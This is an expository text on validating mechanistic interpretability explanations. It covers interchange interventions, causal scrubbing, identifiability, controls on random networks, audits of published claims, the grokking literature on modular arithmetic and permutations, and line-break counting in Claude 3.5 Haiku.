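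Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes a + b, holds the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. A researcher can test this by running the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), while giving those neurons the values they take on a source input, (4, 5, 6). If the proposal is right, the network should add 9, the source's a + b, to 3, the base's c, and output 12. If the neurons hold something else, the output will be different.

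| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the final total | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Without the swap, all four networks answer 6. A probe might also find a + b in the neurons even if the network doesn't use it there. The swap distinguishes all four cases, which is the main reason to intervene in a network instead of only observing it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

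Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

The sum runs over N base–source pairs, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides the underlying theory, which treats an interpretable algorithm as a simplification of the network and holds that the algorithm should respond to interventions as the network does.

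A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rules out accounts that predict different outputs for the swaps tested, but not accounts that predict the same outputs. Researchers also have to think of the right algorithm before they can test it. They may miss the structure that is there if they test the wrong hypotheses, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges.

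### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. It makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is true, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results, while part C and the third number don't matter. If this explanation is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are greater than 3, and C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps together, working back from the output to the inputs.

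Redwood Research applied the method to a small Transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They used a scale on which 100 per cent is the network's normal performance and 0 per cent is its performance with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of their explanation scored 88 and 84 per cent. The full version, which made more specific claims and so permitted more swaps, scored 72 per cent, so some of the details were wrong or missing.

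A second test concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The intervention showed that the simple account of how they work, though plausible, was badly incomplete, since it recovered only 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model. Redwood's researchers raised this to 86 per cent by expanding the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens and information could travel by several other routes.

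A high score is less informative than a low one. Suppose the heads in an explanation add 2 to the margin between right and wrong answers, some heads it omits add 1, and other omitted heads subtract 1. The margin is 2 with or without the omitted heads, so the explanation scores perfectly even though it leaves out two groups of heads that affect the margin. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

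Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, later said its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within a few months. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Someone replied that there were good results on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 72 per cent means that the network keeps that much of its performance under many simultaneous swaps, not that 72 per cent of the mechanism has been explained.

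### Putting parts of an explanation into the network

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing compare final outputs, so an explanation can pass both even if its intermediate steps differ from the network's. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that also cover the intermediate steps.

They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the terms of the explanation, and a function γ translates those terms back into activations. An explanation is valid with error rate ε if four conditions each hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, wherever in the network one applies them:

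1. When the network and the explanation both run from the beginning to a given step, α translates the network's state into the explanation's state.
2. When a single step of the explanation starts from the network's own translated state, it produces the network's next translated state.
3. When the explanation replaces all of the network's steps up to a given point, and γ translates the result back into activations, the network finishes with its usual answer.
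4. When the explanation replaces a single step in this way, the network still gives its usual answer.

The second and fourth conditions are not enough by themselves because small errors compound. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer Transformer that they had trained on a logic problem. The network takes ten conditions such as "x₀ or not x₁" and outputs whether any way of setting five variables to true or false satisfies them all. It was right 99.76 per cent of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer then check them against the 32 possible settings of the variables. If any of those neurons is active, the network outputs yes.

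The first step passed easily. Its translated states matched the explanation on all 80,000 test problems, and replacing it changed the network's answer about 4 per cent of the time. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions. The simple one lists the settings that make each neuron active, while the other uses decision trees to also account for settings that make a neuron less active.

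| Error rate for the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' state differs from the description | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Same, without boosting the active neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists describe the neurons less accurately but preserve the network's answers better. A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore have preferred the less accurate description, which is a strong reason to check the internal states as well.

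The last row shows that the result also depends on how the explanation is translated back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set each active neuron to 2 in the replacement. Without this boost, the answers changed far more often. The result also depends on how internal states are compared. When they tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, it matched perfectly if they treated two intermediate states as equal whenever both had the same later effect. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the middle step never matched. The looser comparison may be reasonable, but it makes the check on internal states partly a check on outputs.

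### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score on these tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique. A network's explanation is "identifiable" if only one candidate meets the standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network that Méloux and colleagues studied computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and accepting either. This network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of the 85 had about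 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect IIA in the same network, with 159 different ways of matching variables to neurons. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer had five neurons instead of two. Fewer than 2 per cent of all the networks had only one perfect match between an algorithm and the neurons.

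These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for larger tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so few experiments could tell one explanation from another. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute up to four functions at once. They also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which is a smaller disagreement than one about the algorithm itself. But the problem is not confined to XOR, since they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

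Méloux and colleagues accept that multiple explanations may not matter to someone who only needs to predict or control the network. But explanations that match on every test so far may differ on untested inputs. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. Lan and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in a small network and a third paper found both partly correct.

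### Controls on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain that some seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random parameters. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment. Yet on 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network's activations still contain information about the words in the sentence. The result rules out treating that success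 as evidence of something the network learned.

More elaborate methods have the same weakness. Researchers often have a language model describe each sparse-autoencoder feature, then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained and randomised Transformers, based on 100 features from each autoencoder. A high score is therefore about as likely for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Circuit searches and methods based on causal abstraction can also produce explanations of random networks.

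Some methods do better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) presents a way of finding features in small groups of raw activations, and repeats the search on randomised versions of three language models. The search found none of 175 features in two of the models and 11 in the third. An open-ended search with 200 candidates per model found only one apparent feature, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". These results are reassuring, although the test used only one random setting of each model's parameters.

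A clean result on a random network shows that the method doesn't find the same thing everywhere, but not that it describes a trained network correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar and also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising one block of layers at a time or using a partly trained copy of the network.

### Audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues examined how often published claims go beyond the evidence for them. They used three levels of causal claim from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

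- association, where A and B occur together;
- intervention, where changing A changes B;
- counterfactual, where changing A would have changed B for this particular input.

Researchers collected 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned one level to each claim's method and one to its wording. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording was at a higher level than the method. A typical example was an activation patching experiment described as finding "the circuit", which suggests that there is no other. In 12.4 per cent the gap was two levels, as when researchers write that a model "encodes" something because a probe can read it.

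The study was a pilot, and its papers were not a random sample. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding, and people checked 43 of the claims, of which 84 per cent needed no correction. Seven language models coded the same claims and agreed moderately well (0.56 on the size of the gap, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but they had trained on much of the same literature, so they could share the same mistakes. The coding also ignored hedges such as "may". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the figure fell to 47 per cent. They stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

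In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten prominent papers for unstated assumptions. A claim based on activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour. None of the ten papers had a section setting out such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five, including Wang and colleagues' paper on name completion, treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately arguing why it should be.

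Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them all. They then had two people code 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions, but this is weak evidence because an abstract could hardly contain one. The coders agreed only 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The audit of ten papers is better evidence, and it supports the modest conclusion that even well-known papers can leave important assumptions unstated.

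Lin and Liu want every causal claim to come with a list of its assumptions, a test of at least one, and a statement of what would change if the assumptions were false. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a paper after publication and post failed replications. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating claims on five dimensions. Listing assumptions seems the easiest of these to adopt, because authors can do it on their own.

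### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu and colleagues offer principles for deciding what an experiment has established. Some repeat earlier warnings that results depend on how one measures and that a network does not necessarily use the information it contains. They also advise researchers to treat the choice between single neurons, features and whole circuits as a hypothesis, and to check which parts of an explanation stay the same across models and training runs.

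The most useful principles distinguish causal relevance, causal role and organisation, which people often confuse. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and a mechanism's organisation is the way these roles depend on one another. Ablation and patching can show relevance directly, but to establish a role, researchers need to predict more than a fall in performance.

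The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small illustrate the difference between showing that a component is relevant and showing what role it plays. If silencing these heads makes the model worse at name completion, they are relevant to that task. Wang and colleagues also proposed that they make the Name Mover Heads attend less to the repeated name. If so, silencing them should make the Name Movers attend more to that name, while the Name Movers should still copy whatever they attend to. Silencing a head that helped the model only in some general way would probably not produce this combination of results.

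Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an example from mice. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain are active in a way that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might need the other. Recordings from an undisturbed mouse would look much the same in all three cases. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced the activity in one half, and it soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both halves, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other after a disturbance.

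Neither experiment would have been enough alone, because recovery after silencing one half could have come from within that half. The same approach could clarify how GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads and their backups are related. An experimenter would silence each group separately, then both together, and compare how much higher the model still scores the right name than the wrong one.

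## Grokking: a regularity and its mechanism revised in turn

The tests described so far examine networks after training, but grokking is a regularity in training itself. A network fits its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then starts getting the new ones right although the data has not changed. Researchers first saw this in the outputs, then looked inside the networks and found that the change was more gradual than it seemed. A theory about the mechanism later predicted two kinds of behaviour that nobody had reported. Researchers still disagree about how some of these networks work, even though the networks have only one layer.

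### Late success on unseen examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers to fill in the missing entries of mathematical tables, including one for division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 discards multiples of 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn from the entries it sees how the numbers are related.

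The network was trained on half of the table and answered nearly all of those examples correctly within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to do equally well.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues measured this on a table for combining permutations of five objects. When the network was trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make training take five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on training examples and new ones rises almost together, so there is little delay.

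The delay also depends on weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other training methods Power and colleagues tried. But the run that took a million steps used no weight decay, which later became a problem for the leading explanation.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer Transformer adds numbers modulo 113 once it has grokked the task. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It began to succeed on the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

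The network adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 and 5 these give

cos = 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

sin = (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

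The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 on the dial, which matches 10 + 5 modulo 12.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer scores 1. On a dial with 113 numbers, however, the next number is only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is hardly a difference. The network gets round this by using several dials, on which the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle k times instead of once:

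score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Nanda and colleagues found five important values of k, which they call key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

To check that the network relies on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation and measured the loss. The loss, which training reduces, is here the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73.

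| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the key frequencies in the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the key frequencies in what the scores read from the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything in the MLP except those frequencies | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss noticeably, while removing any other frequency did not. The improvement in the second and third rows is technically a mismatch between the explanation and the network, as it was when the name-completion circuit outperformed GPT-2 small, but it matters little here because all three losses are practically zero. Nanda and colleagues could also check every possible input, so there were no untested inputs on which the explanation might fail.

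### The general method forms before the jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to find when in training the network began to use them. *Restricted loss* keeps only the key frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the angle method improves. *Excluded loss* removes the key frequencies and covers only the training examples. It is low when the network has memorised those examples, because memorisation hardly uses the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the angle method.

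| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The jump in test accuracy is real, but anyone who studied only the outputs would think the network learned to add several thousand epochs later than it did. The network builds the angle method over some 8,000 epochs in which its answers to new pairs barely improve. The method shows in the test results only during the cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

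These measures can be calculated only after training, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another method of discouraging overfitting, whereas the network in the best-known run by Power and colleagues did.

### Why the network changes its method

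If a network already answers every training example correctly, it is not obvious why further training should change how it does so. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the full quantity that training with weight decay reduces:

total = loss on the training examples + (α/2) × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces equally large scores with a smaller norm. When a memorising circuit and a general one both fit the training examples, training can still lower the total by weakening the less efficient circuit and strengthening the other.

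On this theory, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with these properties, and it reproduced the delay. The simulation never succeeded on new examples when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it succeeded without a delay when they let both circuits grow equally fast.

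The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit already gets it right. Suppose memorising needs one unit of squared norm per example, and the general circuit needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. The general circuit then needs less norm than memorising once there are more than 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the threshold.

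They drew four predictions from this:

1. Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, but the general circuit does not.
2. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, it goes back to memorising and fails on new examples. They call this *ungrokking*, and expected it to set in sharply around the critical size.
3. The accuracy left after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
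4. Near the critical size, a network may settle on a mixture of the two circuits, and improve late but only partially. They call this *semi-grokking*.

To test the first prediction, Varma and colleagues needed networks that each had only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. To get the general circuit, they trained others on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95 per cent of the size of the scores came from the angle method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, and the general ones did not. But the results varied a good deal with the random starting parameters, and the most efficient memorising networks did better than the general ones.

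### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To test for ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed perfect. The change was sharp. Curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical, as the third prediction required. Results were similar on many other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, although the strength of weight decay mattered on a few.

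Networks often forget old examples when they train on new ones, but this does not easily explain the result. These networks had originally seen the pairs they later failed on, and they received no new examples that could have overwritten them. Ordinary forgetting also gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. The third prediction is perhaps the most impressive of the four, because more weight decay does not cause more forgetting, as one would naturally guess if weight decay drives the change. The result is also use-novel, since nobody had reported ungrokking when Varma and colleagues derived it.

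The evidence for semi-grokking is thinner. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, with ten random starts at each of twenty dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and one example reached 83 per cent accuracy. They tested only modular addition, and they acknowledge that the theory allows semi-grokking but does not strictly require it. Some of these networks might also have grokked fully with more time, since another network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs and then rose to 100.

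A network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already grokked and were ungrokking ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the two efficiencies, it would be the same in both cases. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the course of training affects which circuits a network finds. The theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effects and the sharpness of the threshold, but not yet its exact location.

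### Grokking without weight decay

The bigger difficulty is that networks can grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues admit makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that training without weight decay still favours efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking is then possible but usually slower. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) emphasise the size of the parameters more. They argue that training loss and test loss respond differently to the parameter norm, so a network can fit its training data at a norm where it still fails on new data. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables. Varma and colleagues regard the work on non-mathematical data as compatible with their own explanation, since a network with very large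 starting parameters may simply be slow to reach an efficient solution.

More recent work supports a critical dataset size more strongly than it supports efficiency as the cause. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) starts from the critical size and studies grokking below it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trains networks of about 12,000 parameters from many random starts and measures a threshold in how much of the data a network must be trained on. It identifies this threshold with the critical size of Varma and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues also expect the outcome to depend on the amount of data, so finding a threshold doesn't favour one theory over the other.

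The 2026 paper also describes a 2025 finding that complicates the role of weight decay. Without weight decay, training on these tasks can run into a rounding failure in the step that turns scores into probabilities. This failure prevents grokking, and a more stable version of the step fixes it. Some networks that seemed to need weight decay to favour efficient circuits may therefore have needed it partly to avoid the rounding failure.

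### The clock and the pizza

The evidence that networks place numbers on circles turned out to fit more than one way of adding them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer Transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Both arranged the numbers in circles, although one had ordinary attention and the other had constant attention, which did not depend on the input.

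The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. That method has to multiply values from the two inputs, and attention makes this easy. The other network averaged the positions of the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them, and found the answer from the slice of the disc where this midpoint lies. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza. With w = 2πk/59, the two methods give these scores:

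Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 2 + 1 and 10 + 5 both give 3. The midpoint of 2 and 1 is cos 15° = 0.97 from the centre, near the rim, but the midpoint of 10 and 5 is only cos 75° = 0.26 from it. A Pizza network with one dial would therefore score the right answer almost four times as high for 2 + 1 as for 10 + 5, while a Clock network would score it the same for both. For opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre, which gives the Pizza network no information about the answer.

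Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they reduced the network's representation of the numbers to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. With one circle, the network answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention scored 100 per cent with three circles.

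The two mechanisms therefore produce different patterns in the outputs, but seeing the difference requires knowing which outputs to compare. With a single circle, though, the scores of the network with ordinary attention varied with the sum a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues guess that this happens because the network's final step is imprecise.

They also found networks that use several imperfect Pizzas at once, and others that do not use circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method, but anyone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong would still need to treat them as different explanations.

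### Two accounts of combining permutations

A sharper disagreement concerns permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a single permutation. The result depends on which comes first, unlike when adding numbers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks generalise the method of angles. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers that transforms a list of numbers. Mathematicians can also assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two input permutations, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Addition modulo 113 is the special case in which all the matrices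 are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues supported this with tests similar to those of Nanda and colleagues. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they removed the part of the activations that represents the product in the main family, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of random guessing. Restricted and excluded loss again showed memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Across seven mathematical tasks, every network seemed to use the same general method, but networks with different random starts used different families of matrices.

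Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that move object 1 to position 5. Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to position *a*, and the second moves the object in position *b* to position 5. If *a* and *b* are the same, object 1 ends up in position 5. A neuron can check this by giving each position a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and adding the number for *a* to minus the number for *b*. The sum is zero only if the positions match. With enough of these checks, the network can identify the combined permutation without multiplying any matrices.

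Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits their account just as well. They proved that counting the cosets two permutations share can produce the same correlations as comparing their matrices. They looked for signs that the network multiplies matrices and found none, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. Having two accounts that fit most of the same evidence is a small, real instance of the non-identifiability that Méloux and colleagues found in their exhaustive searches.

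A better way to choose between the accounts is to test an intervention for which they predict different results. In these networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, so some mismatches produce the same output as a match. If the coset account is right, replacing a negative total with its absolute value should fix this and improve the network. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks without retraining them. Accuracy was perfect and the loss fell, though the paper's text and table give different figures for the decrease. Reversing the sign of the inputs from both permutations made no difference, as expected, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict the improvement, which makes it stronger evidence for the coset account than another correlation would have been.

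*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned each explanation into a mathematical proof about the network. A good explanation should let someone prove that the network is accurate with less work than checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The coset explanation yielded no useful guarantee for any of the 100 networks, because the idealised network it describes was too far from the real one. A third explanation, based on sets of vectors that the permutations rearrange, yielded a guarantee of nearly 100 per cent accuracy for about half of the networks and no guarantee for the rest.

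The failed proofs show that the coset description leaves out details on which the network's accuracy depends. The neurons may still use cosets, since a broadly correct description can be too rough for a proof. For some of the networks where the third explanation failed, the paper identifies parts that do not match it, so these failures are at least partly due to the explanation and not just the proof technique.

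### Beyond small tables

Some of these mechanisms appear on other tasks, such as multiplication modulo a prime number. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) orders the numbers by their exponents and finds that the network uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. According to the paper, earlier researchers had looked for the wrong kind of frequency, and so had thought that networks multiply in a much messier way than they add, using nearly every frequency.

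In 2022, Power and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this. The network's inputs are arbitrary symbols, so multiplication modulo a prime p, with zero left out, is indistinguishable from addition modulo p − 1. That alone was reason enough to doubt a mechanistic claim that the two tasks needed fundamentally different algorithms.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and must produce a picture of their sum. This generator too combines periodic features with trigonometric identities. The result extends the mechanism to a different kind of network and input, but the task is still modular addition.

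Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other statistical methods that lack the mechanism Varma and colleagues describe. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a neural network contains a memorising circuit and a general one that compete in the way they propose.

Even with every input available and well-understood mathematics, Stander and colleagues found it hard to be confident about a one-layer network. Varma and colleagues are also cautious about larger models. Their explanation of the sudden jump assumes there are no intermediate methods between memorising, which is quick to learn but inefficient, and an efficient general method that is slow to learn. A language model has circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how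 fast they form. Each might replace memorised answers at a different time, and the model's overall accuracy could then rise smoothly, without a visible jump.

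## Testing circuits in language models on new inputs

Researchers can run a grokking network on every possible input, but a language model accepts too many texts for that, so they have to choose which ones to test an explanation on. The most useful texts are those for which the explanation predicts something people would not otherwise expect.

One such prediction succeeded in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers' work explaining how the model breaks lines of text led them to a two-character string that disrupts its line breaking. Another prediction failed in GPT-2 small. If the three-step explanation of name completion were right, the model would be unable to choose between two names when both appear twice, but it usually still chooses correctly.

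### Counting characters

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that continues such text has to start a new line whenever the next word would not fit. People can see how much room is left, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, without their lengths.

In one prompt from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), lines are at most 50 characters long and the text stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". That last line has 42 characters, and a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", and the line would reach only 46 characters. The right prediction therefore depends on the length of a word the model has not yet produced.

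Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places by the third line. They then worked out how it does this, in three stages.

The first stage is a count of the characters since the last line break. After the second layer, a simple linear probe explains 98.5 per cent of the variation in this count. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, rather than the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface of this kind a manifold. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65.

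To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, the model would need very large activations at the far end. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, the points can be well separated while all staying about the same distance from the centre.

Several attention heads build the count together. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention left on the line break therefore shows roughly how many tokens have passed. The head effectively multiplies this number by four, the average number of characters per token, and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so their sum is more precise than any one of them. Five heads in the first layer explain 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two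 layers explain 97 per cent.

### Comparing the count with the width

The second stage compares the count with the line width. At each line break, the model records the length of the line that just ended on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the query for a given count best matches the key for a slightly larger width. As the text approaches the limit, these heads attend strongly to the previous line break.

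A circle shows the idea in simplified form. Suppose the count i is at angle iθ, the width k is at angle kθ, and a head turns the count by a further δθ. The fit between query and key is then

fit = cos((k − i − δ)θ)

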